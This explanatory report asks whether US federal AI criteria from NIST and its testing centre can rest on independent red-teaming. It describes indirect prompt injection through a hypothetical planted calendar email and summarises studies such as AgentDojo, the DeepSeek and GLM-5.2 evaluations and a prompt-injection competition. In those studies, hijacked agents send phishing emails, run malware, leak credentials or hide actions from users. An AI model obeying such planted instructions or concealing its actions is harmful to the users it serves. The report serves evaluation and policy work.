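# Whether federal AI safety criteria can rest on independent red-teaming research

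## Who writes federal AI criteria, and what red-teaming is

Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system, with the permission of its owner or host, to find out how it fails. Armies and computer-security firms did this long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence. AI developers now attack their own models before release, and government testers attack some of them too. So do outside red teams, which are university groups, non-profits and specialist companies that belong to neither the government nor the developer. US officials are writing criteria for AI. A criterion is a stated requirement that officials ask an AI system or its developer to meet, with a way of testing whether they meet it. Outside red teams produce some of the evidence available to these officials, and people disagree about how far a national criterion can rest on it.

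### NIST and the force of voluntary guidance

The main civilian source of federal technical guidance on AI is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Department of Commerce agency whose older work is in measurement. NIST does not regulate AI, so it cannot license a model, fine a developer or block a release. Its AI guidance is advisory, although a few of its other documents, notably its security standards for government computers, bind federal agencies. The Associated Press report published in Spanish by N+ as *Preocupa Independencia de la División de EUA que Evalúa Seguridad* draws a contrast with cars, for which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration runs crash tests with dummies, shares the data with the public and sets national safety standards.

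In a recent example of this advice, NIST published a list of ten practices on 16 October 2026 with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). The list is for organisations that train or test AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with tools such as a browser or a mail account. According to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include giving an agent only the access its task needs, preparing ways to cut it off quickly, and using independent external auditors. No federal rule requires companies to follow any of the ten.

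Advice of this kind carries more weight when someone with the power to impose it adopts it, as the federal government can do as a customer. NIST has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support AI evaluation at the procurement stage for USAi, a service through which federal agencies try out and use AI models. A vendor that wants the sale then has a reason to meet a criterion that no statute imposes. The Pentagon has for years written NIST's security requirements for sensitive unclassified information into its contracts, and suppliers must follow them or risk losing the contract. A bank or hospital can include similar terms in its contract with an AI supplier.

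State law is another route. Texas's 2025 AI governance act, for example, gives a company a defence if it catches a violation through its own review while substantially following NIST's risk framework for generative AI. It is uncertain how long this route will stay open. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), New York and California have passed laws on frontier models (the most capable ones), but a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would temporarily override certain state AI laws, and the Justice Department has joined a lawsuit against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination.

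Private bodies such as ISO or IEEE can also use NIST's text as the starting point for a voluntary consensus standard. Their members agree on the standard in an open process, and it binds only where a law or contract adopts it. NIST's advice can therefore become a legal or contractual requirement years later. The purchasing officer or legislator who adopts the standard will probably not repeat the tests behind it, so there is good reason to ask early how strong those tests were.

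### One testing centre, three names

Inside NIST, a small centre does most of the hands-on testing of advanced models. The Biden administration set it up in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Under that name, according to NIST, it tested a model with its British counterpart before release and published draft guidelines for public comment.

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He presented the change as a break with regulation in the name of national security. The centre stayed within NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisers and staff at the time, and became industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing commercial AI. CAISI later evaluated several Chinese models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2.

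Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) recounts that President Trump began calling artificial intelligence "super intelligence" in September 2026. The third name followed that autumn, when CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The work changed less than the name. The mandate in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* opens with the tasks that SSTI, a non-profit that follows innovation policy, listed after the 2025 announcement, with "SI" in place of "AI".

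CAISI writes guidelines and best practices for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps industry develop voluntary standards. For its testing work, it signs voluntary agreements with private developers and evaluators, leads unclassified evaluations of capabilities that may endanger national security, and examines foreign systems for backdoors and other covert behaviour. Its tasks also include representing US interests abroad against regulation that the government considers burdensome.

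The word "evaluators" matters most to outside red teams because it gives CAISI a formal reason to work with them. The mandate directs the centre's evaluations towards "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". Convincing evidence from an outside team that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice would fit poorly into that programme, though other parts of NIST could take it up. Still, the change from "safety" in the centre's first name to "security" in its mandate narrows the kinds of finding that have an obvious federal reader.

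### The testing framework of August 2026

Agencies other than NIST are largely responsible for federal testing of the strongest models' hacking ability. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave the Treasury, the NSA and CISA sixty days to set up a testing process and a framework for cooperation with developers. All three must consult the Secretary of Commerce, who acts through NIST's director in these consultations.

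The testing process is classified and assesses the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the NSA decides whether a model has reached the threshold set in that process, which makes it a "covered frontier model". Under the framework, a willing developer can ask the government whether a model still under development meets the designation, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and help choose those partners. The order states that it creates no licensing or permit requirement.

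Officials met the deadline. Stanciuc (2026) reported on 4 August, in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, that the tests measure how well frontier models can attack other people's systems, and that they are run before the models are released. Hacking ability is a narrower subject than AI safety. Much red-teaming instead measures how easily a stranger can turn a model against the person using it, and a model that is poor at hacking may still be vulnerable to this.

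The criteria are secret. A White House official confirmed that the framework was final but did not describe its contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Officials then told a handful of technology firms that they would not publish it, according to people familiar with the meeting cited in Semafor's *White House’s AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that the text was still unpublished on 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration that month. The administration still declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

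Industry's complaint is mostly practical. Firms that officials did not brief may stay away from a review they know little about, and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that the arrangement amounted to a "de facto licensing regime". *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, a commentary in Homeland Security News Wire, argues that independent scholars cannot check a test when they know neither its criteria nor its evaluators. It accepts that details useful to attackers should stay classified, but calls for targeted restrictions instead of a blanket one.

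Keeping the tests secret seems reasonable, but the government could still publish the threshold, as an examination board can publish its pass mark without releasing the questions. There may be a case for hiding the threshold too, if it would tell adversaries what the NSA can detect, but the White House did not answer when Semafor asked for its reasons. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the people who set the threshold used outside red-teaming, or used it well. The public can examine only the criteria in NIST's open guidance and in the contracts, laws and standards that borrow from it.

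### An email with an instruction in it

Suppose a red team is testing an AI assistant that reads an office worker's mail and keeps her calendar. With permission, the testers plant a message in her inbox that tells the assistant to add an entry called "Blue Elephant" to the calendar. The worker then asks the assistant to summarise the morning's messages. If the entry appears, the assistant has followed an instruction from the planted message that the worker never gave.

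The entry is harmless but stands in for a worse action, such as forwarding a confidential file. In this technique, called indirect prompt injection or agent hijacking, an attacker places hostile instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. It can succeed because the model receives both the user's request and the email as text and has no certain way to determine which one has authority.

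Before they start, the testers write down a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and controls, and what resources he has. This attacker wants the calendar entry. He knows that the worker uses an assistant but not which model runs it. He controls the wording of one email, and has no access to the worker's request or the assistant's settings. He can write ten versions of the email but can't see how any of them performs. An attacker who could see the results and revise the email to suit this assistant would be making an adaptive attack, which is a harder test.

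An attempt is one fresh run with the same inbox, the same request and one version of the hostile email. A model may behave differently on two identical runs, so the testers run each version five times, which makes fifty attempts.

A judge must then decide which attempts succeeded. The judge may be a person, a program or another AI model. Here it is a short program that checks the calendar for the entry after each run, and it will hardly ever be wrong. If the attacker had aimed for a misleading summary instead, the judge would have had to decide what counts as misleading, and two careful judges could have scored the same run differently.

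Say the program finds the entry after six of the fifty runs. The attack success rate, the share of attempts judged to have succeeded, is 12 percent. If all six successes came from two of the ten emails, then 20 percent of the emails worked at least once. Both figures are correct, so a reader who sees only one needs to know whether the testers counted runs or emails. The 12 percent also depends on this attacker's ten emails and his lack of knowledge about the model, so another attacker could get a different rate against the same assistant.

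Even a clear red-teaming result may fall outside a criterion. The practices of October 2026 define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant *uninstructed* actions. According to The National Law Review, an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed, since an adversary gave the instruction. The Blue Elephant entry would therefore not be a control incident. The definition is sensible for its purpose, which is to cover agents that deviate on their own, but a company could report no control incidents while its assistant kept following malicious instructions in emails.

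### Benchmarks, audits and bug bounties

Other ways of checking the same assistant give different kinds of evidence. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored tasks. The testers would have one if they gave the same ten emails to every assistant on the market. The scores would be easy to compare, but a developer could train its assistant on those ten emails and leave it vulnerable to an eleventh, which a red team would be free to write. In practice the two methods overlap, because the attacks a red team finds this year can become next year's benchmark.

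An audit checks a system or an organisation against requirements that already exist. An auditor might ask whether the developer ran the email tests it had promised, fixed the problems they found and kept the records. An audit therefore needs a criterion before it begins, whereas a red team can start from a suspicion. Under the Trump administration's voluntary AI accord, however, auditors could be hired a month before the standards are in place. The six technology companies that signed it agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported.

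A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay anyone who reports a flaw of a stated kind. It attracts many people with different approaches, and the system's owner learns which attacks worked but seldom how many failed. A bounty can therefore prove that a flaw exists, but without the number of failed attacks, nobody can calculate an attack success rate.

Suppose the calendar testers work at a university and send NIST their emails, their judging program and their 12 percent result. NIST could warn developers that assistants sometimes follow instructions in the emails they read. It could recommend that every developer run a test of the same design before release. Or it could write a criterion requiring an assistant to keep the rate below 10 percent, which a purchasing agency might then copy into a contract. The same fifty runs might be more than enough to support the warning but far too few to support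 the limit. The question about federal criteria and outside red-teaming is therefore which uses of outside findings are justified for which kinds of criteria.

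## What it means for a standards body to rely on a finding

NIST could use the calendar test, with its ten hostile emails and fifty runs, for anything from a warning to a pass mark. This section separates five uses, ordered by how much of the finding has to be right for each. The categories are unofficial, and their names do not appear in the federal rules on evidence.

| Level of reliance | What the standards body takes | Example |
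|---|---|---|
| Notice | The fact that a hazard exists | NIST warns developers that email assistants sometimes obey instructions in the mail they read. |
| Method | The test procedure | NIST recommends that developers plant hostile emails in a dummy inbox and check the calendar after each run. |
| Material | The attacks or the test environment | NIST runs the university's ten emails against other companies' assistants. |
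| Number | A limit drawn from reported rates | A criterion caps the attack success rate at 10 percent because the better assistants in outside tests stayed below that. |
| Verdict | One system's result, as proof that it meets a criterion | A purchasing agency accepts the university's report as proof that a vendor's assistant stays under the cap. |

Notice is the use that requires the least evidence. If the planted entry appeared in the calendar even once, this assistant can obey a stranger's email. This holds only if the judge was right and the attacker in the test had only the powers that a real one could get. A warning to the whole industry also implies that other assistants share the weakness, so NIST would want to see the attack succeed against at least one more product.

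NIST can adopt the method and still doubt the 12 percent figure. The method does need to produce similar results when two competent teams follow the same written procedure on the same assistant. It also needs construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its users claim it measures. Checking the calendar shows whether an assistant obeys one harmless kind of planted instruction. If the criterion is about leaking confidential files, someone must show that the two weaknesses are correlated.

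To reuse the ten emails themselves, NIST would need to know how the team chose them, who has seen them and whether they still work. If the university kept only the emails that beat one company's assistant, that assistant will tend to look worse than its rivals on the same set, even if it is no less secure. Developers may also have trained their products on the emails since the team released them.

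A limit needs to be based on a rate that would hold up if someone repeated the test. Six successes in fifty runs give a 95 percent confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data, of roughly 6 to 24 percent. The true rate could therefore be well under a 10 percent cap or more than twice the cap. This interval also assumes that the runs were independent, which is generous when each email was used in five of them. More runs and more emails would narrow the range, but no experiment can settle what rate is tolerable, because that depends on what a success leads to. One success in ten may be a nuisance if it adds a calendar entry but a disaster if it makes a bank transfer.

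A standards body can rely on a red team's verdict about a model only if the test method and the limit for passing are sound, the team is competent and has no stake in the outcome, and the version it tested is the one on sale. If the developer changes the model a week later, the report covers only the earlier version.

### The preference for consensus standards

The *National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995* requires federal agencies to use technical standards that voluntary consensus bodies have developed or adopted, unless doing so would be unlawful or "otherwise impractical". If an agency makes an exception, its head must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' budgets and rules.

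Under Circular A-119, OMB's instructions to agencies on standards (OMB, 2016), a consensus body must let interested parties take part, keep any single interest from dominating, follow fair procedures and hear appeals. It must also aim for general agreement, though not unanimity. A university red team does none of this, so its test procedure is not a consensus standard, however rigorous it is. But a standards body could adopt the procedure, which would have the same legal effect as developing it.

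Agencies will often have no AI testing standard to prefer. *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development* (Lane, 2026), written under an agreement with NIST, repeats NIST's observation that relatively few projects of the main international committee on AI standards have focused on measurement. Lane cites a definition under which standards should rest on the consolidated results of science, technology and experience. Red-teaming methods that change quickly are hard to consolidate. Where no suitable consensus standard exists, OMB lets an agency use another standard or write its own. If a consensus body is likely to publish a usable standard in time, the agency should instead take part in that work or follow it.

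The circular favours some levels of reliance over others. OMB counts test methods as standards, and it advises agencies that methods of measurement or testing that are mainly empirical usually need less scrutiny than standards with less objective content. That advice fits the program that checks the calendar much better than it fits a test for misleading summaries.

OMB leaves the level of acceptable risk to the agencies, so officials still decide on any numerical limit, even when research informs it. OMB also prefers performance standards, which state a required result and leave the means open, such as a cap on the attack success rate rather than an order to install a particular filter. The circular therefore encourages agencies to use numbers, which are harder to support with red-teaming than warnings or methods are.

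Verdicts fall under what OMB calls conformity assessment, which is any demonstration that a product meets specified requirements, from a supplier's own declaration to third-party certification. OMB does not favor any one form. It asks agencies to weigh the confidence they need and the consequences of a failure against the cost of proving compliance. An agency could accept an outside red team's report on that basis, but it is not required to.

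The circular applies to procurement, regulation and "other mission-related activities", so it clearly covers an agency that copies a test into a purchasing contract. It is less clear whether it covers advice that NIST writes for private developers. Agencies must justify "government-unique" standards, which the government develops for its own use, and such advice does not quite fit that definition. The circular was still in use recently, since the Department of Commerce filed a report on its activities under it for fiscal year 2025.

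### What the government may repeat as its own view

A second set of rules concerns the quality of information. Congress passed the Information Quality Act as part of a spending law for fiscal year 2001. OMB's *Guidelines for Ensuring and Maximizing the Quality, Objectivity, Utility, and Integrity* (2002) put it into effect across the government, and agencies then wrote their own versions. NIST last updated its guidelines in July 2026.

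None of this binds an outside red team that publishes its own work. The rules apply when an agency distributes a finding in a way that suggests the agency agrees with it. NIST can link to the university's paper without triggering them, but guidance that repeated the 12 percent as fact would trigger them. Under its guidelines, NIST may base a product or policy on third-party information only if it is "of known quality", and it must disclose any limitations, assumptions and uncertainties. In the calendar case, NIST would have to disclose that the test used ten emails, that each was run five times, and that the attacker could not see his results.

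Information must also be objective, which means accurate, reliable and unbiased in substance and presentation. OMB presumes that work is objective if it has passed independent external peer review, such as a journal's, but anyone can rebut the presumption with persuasive evidence. OMB considered journal review insufficient for information with large effects on policy, and cited a case in which a researcher had falsified results published in *Science*. Red teams that publish only preprints or company reports do not get this presumption.

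Stricter rules cover "influential" information, which has a clear and substantial impact on important public policies or private sector decisions. It must be reproducible, which for OMB means that a qualified person could apply the same methods to the same data and reach a similar result. OMB does not expect anyone to repeat every experiment, and it cites the radiation exposures after Chernobyl as something nobody could feasibly repeat.

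A careful red team can meet OMB's reproducibility requirement even if no one can check whether its attack would work again. Another group could apply the judging program to the logs of the fifty runs and count the same six successes. Fifty new runs might produce four successes or nine, and no one can make new runs once the developer has retired the model.

OMB's 2004 peer review bulletin also requires agencies to have influential scientific information peer reviewed before they release it. Stricter requirements apply to "highly influential" assessments, which could have an impact of more than $500 million in a year, or are novel, controversial or precedent-setting. A national criterion for AI safety could easily be all three. However, NIST states that, as a non-regulatory agency, it does not expect to issue influential scientific information, and it keeps no agenda of documents awaiting such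 review. The bulletin is still in force but has little effect on NIST's voluntary guidance.

NIST bases this position on a 2019 OMB memo, which defines information as influential when it is a principal basis for a federal decision. A voluntary guide does not by itself determine any such decision. But the definition in NIST's own guidelines also covers private sector decisions, and a guide that the Pentagon copies into its contracts may affect a great many of those.

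OMB considered a similar delay in 2002. In its example, agencies release five peer-reviewed studies that nobody expects to matter much, and two years later one agency bases a far-reaching regulation on them. That agency must check whether the studies meet the reproducibility standard. It may still use a study that falls short if it is open about the methods and shows how it tested the result.

The heavier duty therefore moves to whichever federal agency makes the finding binding. This is reasonable as long as that agency examines the evidence behind NIST's guide, but a state legislature or a bank that borrows the text has no such duty. A bill, the *Information Quality Assurance Act of 2025*, would close part of the gap by requiring agencies to put on the record the critical factual material behind both their guidance and their rules. The House has passed it, and its last progress listed on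 Congress.wiki was on 25 February 2026.

Anyone who uses, benefits from or is harmed by information that NIST has issued may ask for a correction, but they bear the burden of proof. NIST tries to reply within 60 days. A developer could use this procedure if NIST guidance repeated a faulty attack rate for its product.

### The 2025 order on science

President Trump added further requirements in May 2025 with Executive Order 14303, *Restoring Gold Standard Science*. The order lists nine properties of good science, among them reproducibility, openness about error, unbiased peer review, acceptance of negative results and freedom from conflicts of interest. Federal employees who use science in decisions must document its uncertainties and weigh each piece of evidence by its quality and relevance, including its design, replicability and data transparency.

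These duties apply whether or not the information is influential, so they cover voluntary guidance more directly than the peer review bulletin does. NIST staff who rely on the 12 percent figure should record how uncertain it is and compare it with other evidence. However, the order applies to national security functions only as far as the head of the agency decides, which could matter a great deal here because much of the mandate of NIST's AI testing centre concerns national security.

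One provision of the order could count against red-teaming, because it says employees should rely on "highly unlikely and overly precautionary assumptions and scenarios" only where the law requires it or the scenario is otherwise pertinent to the decision. Red teams deliberately look for bad cases, and a developer could object that few criminals would go to so much trouble. But the order's examples are a population projection for right whales and a climate scenario, and neither involves an adversary looking for the weakest point. An unlikely attack can become common once someone finds that it works. A written threat model at least lets officials judge the assumed attacker's skill and resources for themselves.

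Agencies are still carrying out the order. The White House science office issued guidance in June 2025, but according to the Department of Commerce it concerns generating science, so agencies depend mostly on the order's own text when they use other people's findings. The Department of Commerce's *Gold Standard Science Implementation Plan* (2025) followed in August. Annual reports are due by 1 September from 2026 onwards, according to ExecutiveGov, and HHS (2026), the federal health department, has published one. In May 2026 OMB proposed a rule that would require recipients of federal awards to commit to the policy, according to Harvard EELP's *Federal Environmental Justice Tracker* (2026). If finalized, the rule would apply to outside red teams that work on federal grants.

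Critics distrust the order's effects more than the nine conditions it lists. In *A Not So Happy Anniversary*, a post for the Union of Concerned Scientists, Barbati-Dajches (2026) argues that the order has weakened the policies that let government scientists work independently and speak honestly. Alleged violations go to a senior appointee chosen by the agency head. An appointee who disliked a red team's finding could perhaps use the reproducibility requirement to set it aside, since few findings meet all nine conditions.

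### Attack data that nobody can safely publish

Suppose the university finds a few emails that make most assistants on the market forward confidential files, and no developer has a fix yet. Publishing the emails could help criminals use them, but if the team withholds them, readers have to trust the result without being able to check it. The team could also release some attacks and withhold the rest, as the organisers of one red-teaming competition did.

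OMB allows for confidential data in general, though the examples it names are private records, trade secrets and intellectual property. When confidentiality prevents publication, an agency must carry out especially rigorous robustness checks and document them. It must always disclose the data sources, quantitative methods and assumptions behind the result. OMB also suggests that a qualified outsider could redo the analysis under the same promise of confidentiality.

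One robustness check for the calendar test would be to drop the most successful emails and recalculate the success rate. If two of the ten emails produced all six successes, dropping them would lower the rate from 12 percent to zero. NIST could report this drop without publishing either email, and readers would see how much the result depends on those two.

The 2025 order is stricter. An agency must publish the data it holds behind influential information as far as is practicable, subject to the law and to policies that protect national security, sensitive personal information or confidential business information. A university's hostile emails do not obviously fall into any of these categories. NIST could argue that releasing them is not practicable. It could also avoid the duty by not taking copies, but then its staff could not check the finding. The duty does not arise as long as NIST regards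 its guidance as non-influential, but a purchasing agency that based a binding limit on the same emails would have to deal with it.

How much the secrecy matters depends on how the finding is used. NIST can issue a warning without the emails once its staff or a trusted outsider has seen one of them succeed. It can also publish the procedure and let other teams write their own attacks. A number or a verdict is harder to defend, because a vendor that fails a secret test cannot tell whether the test was fair. A consensus body would have a similar problem, since its members cannot properly debate attacks they are not allowed to read. Private testing arrangements could reduce the problem, but when guidance is voluntary, the main pressure on NIST to set one up comes from its own requirement that outside information be of known quality.

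### The EPA's rule on undisclosed data

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has already fought over evidence of this kind. In January 2021, in the last weeks of the first Trump administration, it issued a rule on dose-response studies, which estimate how harm to health rises with exposure to a pollutant. Under the rule, the EPA would give greater consideration to studies whose underlying data were available for independent validation when such studies were pivotal to a major regulation or an influential document, though the administrator could grant exemptions. A 2018 draft would have required public access to the data.

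Supporters argued that people who bear the cost of a regulation should be able to check the science behind it. Opponents replied that many of the best studies of air pollution use medical records that researchers have promised to keep private. The EPA would have to discount those studies even if nobody had found an error in them. One of the best known is the Harvard Six Cities study, which linked fine particles in the air to earlier deaths. OMB also uses it in its example of how to check confidential data. The Health Effects Institute, a research body jointly funded by the EPA and the motor industry, gave a separate team access to the records, and in 2000 that team largely confirmed the original results.

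Environmental groups challenged the rule in a federal court in Montana. The EPA had relied on a "housekeeping" statute that lets agencies regulate their internal procedures, and had put the rule into effect immediately. On 27 January 2021 Judge Brian Morris held that the rule was substantive, because it determined how much weight the agency would give to evidence, and that the EPA should have waited the usual 30 days. By his reasoning, the housekeeping statute could not authorize the rule either. On 1 February he vacated the rule at the request of the EPA, by then under the Biden administration. He did not decide whether agencies are right to discount studies with undisclosed data.

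Both arguments apply to red-teaming. If officials gave less weight to every finding whose attack data is secret, they would tend to discount the most dangerous weaknesses and favour the harmless ones, which teams can publish freely. But if they accepted such findings without checking them, a company could lose a contract over a number that no outsider had examined.

Medical records and hostile emails are kept secret for different reasons, which limits the comparison. A researcher can sometimes release medical records after removing the names, but the dangerous part of a hostile email is the text itself. An attack may also become safe to publish once developers have fixed the weakness, whereas a patient's records remain private for decades.

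Findings about an AI system are also much easier to check independently. The Harvard researchers followed thousands of people for well over a decade, and nobody could repeat that work in time for a regulation. A second red team can write its own emails and test the same assistant within weeks, if the developer still offers that version and gives the team access. The second team's rate will differ somewhat from the first's, but the team can show whether the weakness is real without seeing the original emails. The EPA's opponents could fairly argue that the choice was often between a confidential study and no comparable study. A standards body that wants to base a limit on secret attack data can seldom make that argument, so it has less excuse for relying on one team's unchecked number.

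## Outside red-teaming already used in federal work

NIST's testing centre has used outside red-teaming in at least three pieces of published work since January 2025. It extended an academic test suite for agent hijacking, compared Chinese and American models partly by using public tests and attacks, and helped analyse a competition in which hundreds of people attacked AI agents for prizes. In all three it relied more on the outsiders' methods and attacks than on their numerical results.

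### AgentDojo and the 2025 hijacking study

AgentDojo is an open-source test suite that researchers at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, built to measure how easily attackers can hijack AI agents. It simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging program Slack. As in the Blue Elephant test, each test gives the agent a user's request and hides an attacker's task in the data the agent reads.

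In January 2025, staff at CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, published their experiments with the suite in a post titled *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*. They tested agents running on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released by Anthropic in October 2024. In AgentDojo's own results, this model was among the best at resisting hijacking.

The staff first spent several days improving the suite, fixing bugs in its scenarios and connecting it to Inspect, a general framework for AI evaluations. The U.S. AI Safety Institute released this version as *AgentDojo-Inspect*, and most of the bug fixes have since been added to the Swiss original. The staff also added attack tasks for three risks AgentDojo had not covered: running a malicious program on the user's computer, stealing data in bulk, and sending personalised phishing emails to people the user was due to meet.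 The agent frequently obeyed the hostile instructions for all three risks.

AgentDojo's strongest existing attack succeeded 11 percent of the time. The staff then wrote new attacks for this model with red teamers from the centre's counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). They developed the attacks on randomly selected user requests in the office workspace and tested them on requests they had held back, so an attack could not score well just by suiting the requests used to develop it. The strongest new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, although the team had developed them only for the workspace.

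An official who relied on the published attacks would therefore have estimated the model's hijacking rate at about a seventh of what a determined red team achieved. The ETH Zurich researchers' settings and scoring could reveal the weakness once someone had written attacks for this model. The comparison between model versions was also misleading. The upgraded Sonnet resisted the older attacks much better than its predecessor, but CAISI gives no rate for the new attacks on the predecessor, so the study doesn't show how much safer the upgrade was.

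The staff also looked separately at five attack tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger, through passing on a security code, to stealing and deleting files and demanding a ransom for them. The average success rate was 57 percent on a single attempt and 80 percent with 25 attempts at each attack. If an attacker can easily send another email tomorrow, the higher figure is more realistic.

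The averages also combine harms of very different severity. Running a malicious script often succeeded and could give the attacker a way into the whole computer. Stealing files succeeded much less often but would do far more damage than a stray email, so a single limit on the average rate would not suit both.

In this study the centre borrowed AgentDojo's test design, simulated settings and starting attacks, repaired and extended them, and made its own measurements. Its own red teamers and those of a partner agency enabled it to discover that the published attacks were too weak. A standards body without such staff would have had only the 11 percent figure from those attacks.

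The percentages are out of date because they describe a model released two years ago. The centre had the same problem with published attacks again when it tested a Chinese model in 2026.

### The DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 the centre, by then called CAISI, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan had directed it to evaluate frontier models from China. For comparison, the centre also tested OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, it used 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, and had built the private ones with academic institutions and other federal agencies.

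Most of the benchmarks measured ability or cost, but some tested resistance to attack. Agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than the American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. In simulation, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' login credentials. The centre also tried a jailbreak, a way of presenting a request so that a model answers what its developer trained it to refuse. With the jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, and the American models to 8 percent.

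NIST describes the jailbreak as a common technique, so the jailbreak figures depended on outside material. Its announcement does not name the hijacking tests, but outside researchers had already established the method of planting instructions in an agent's data. However, the centre reached its own verdict on DeepSeek and did not rely on an outside red team to judge whether one model was less secure than another.

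The announcement gives the hijacking result only as a ratio. Twelve times more likely could mean 12 percent against 1 percent, or 60 percent against 5 percent. A ratio is enough to warn buyers that the models differ, but a federal limit would have to be based on the actual rates.

The politics around the report made it harder to read carefully. Commerce Secretary Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report* (2025) prominently featured the phrase "adversary AI". Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) collected reactions, including a statement that the evaluation confirmed old warnings about Chinese models and an argument for keeping those models off government devices.

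One objection to the comparison is that the centre ran the models under different conditions. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that the centre tested downloaded copies of DeepSeek's models rather than the developer's own online service. Customers normally reach closed models such as GPT-5 through an online service, where the developer can add filters that catch attacks before or after the model handles them. The test may therefore have compared DeepSeek's models without filters to closed models with them.

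CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, discusses this problem. In its security tests, the American models had the filters that the public gets, while the Chinese ones had no added filters. CAISI explained that the Chinese models' setup matches what users get when they run an open model on their own servers, and warned that the Chinese developers' online services might give different results. This is a fair defence for an agency or company that downloads the model, but it does not help someone who wants to know how safe DeepSeek's own app is.

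Critics could also suspect the centre of choosing tests on which Chinese models do badly. CAISI (2026) says it committed to its benchmarks for evaluating DeepSeek V4 Pro in advance, so that it could not choose them based on the results. That is a good precaution, but the evaluation covered only capability and cost. It reported no hijacking rates, so it cannot be used to check the 2025 security findings.

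The GLM-5.2 report does contain hijacking tests, and their results were more favourable to the Chinese model. CAISI used HijackEval, a private benchmark in which agents work with invented emails, calendar entries and documents. It collected 31 hijacking attacks from public sources, used a development set to pick the best one for each model, task and document type, and then measured that attack on separate test cases. None of the public attacks hijacked GLM-5.2.

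CAISI then used an automated system that searches for attacks suited to each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more rounds than the other open models but fewer than the closed American ones. The automated test covered only one attacker task and one way of delivering the attack, and CAISI concluded only that GLM-5.2 is "probably" more robust than other open models. A test suite designed to embarrass Chinese developers would be unlikely to produce this result. The result also shows again that a good score against known attacks proves little, since the zero on those attacks alone would have made GLM-5.2 look immune.

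### The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

Gray Swan AI, a company that hosts red-teaming competitions, supplied the third body of evidence. Its first large contest for AI agents ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Participants attacked through the chat itself or through material that the agent read.

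The US AI Safety Institute and UK AISI coordinated the judging of that contest. AI systems made the initial decisions, and experts were available to settle appeals. The centre thus helped decide what counted as a success, although private organisers had designed the contest. The organisers built a benchmark of 4,700 attacks from the entries and planned to keep its leaderboard private so developers could not train their models on the test.

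The later contest, the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, was smaller and dealt only with hostile instructions in outside material. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants competed for $40,000 over three weeks. After removing duplicates, the researchers counted 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. The organisers wrote 41 scenarios in which agents used tools, wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. They used four of these in a trial round and left them out of the published success rates.

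To succeed, an attack usually had to make the assistant take a harmful action without telling the user. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails, and a hostile marketing email contains instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read. The assistant has to do this and then give the user a normal-looking summary that leaves out the deadline. The attack fails if the assistant mentions it to the user, because the user could still undo the damage.

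The organisers judged attacks in two ways. A program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. An AI model scored the agent's final answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, such as whether it gave any hint of the attack, and the answer had to clear a threshold of 7 on each. The organisers took this threshold from earlier competitions and did not tune it on the new data. Thirty-two scenarios used both judges, seven used only the program and two used only the model.

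The model's decisions are more open to dispute than the program's, as with the misleading summary in the calendar example. A threshold of 6 or 8 could also have produced a different count. A federal limit based on the Arena's rates would have to adopt its definition of success, including the requirement that the agent conceal the action. A criterion for file theft might reasonably count a theft even if the agent admitted it.

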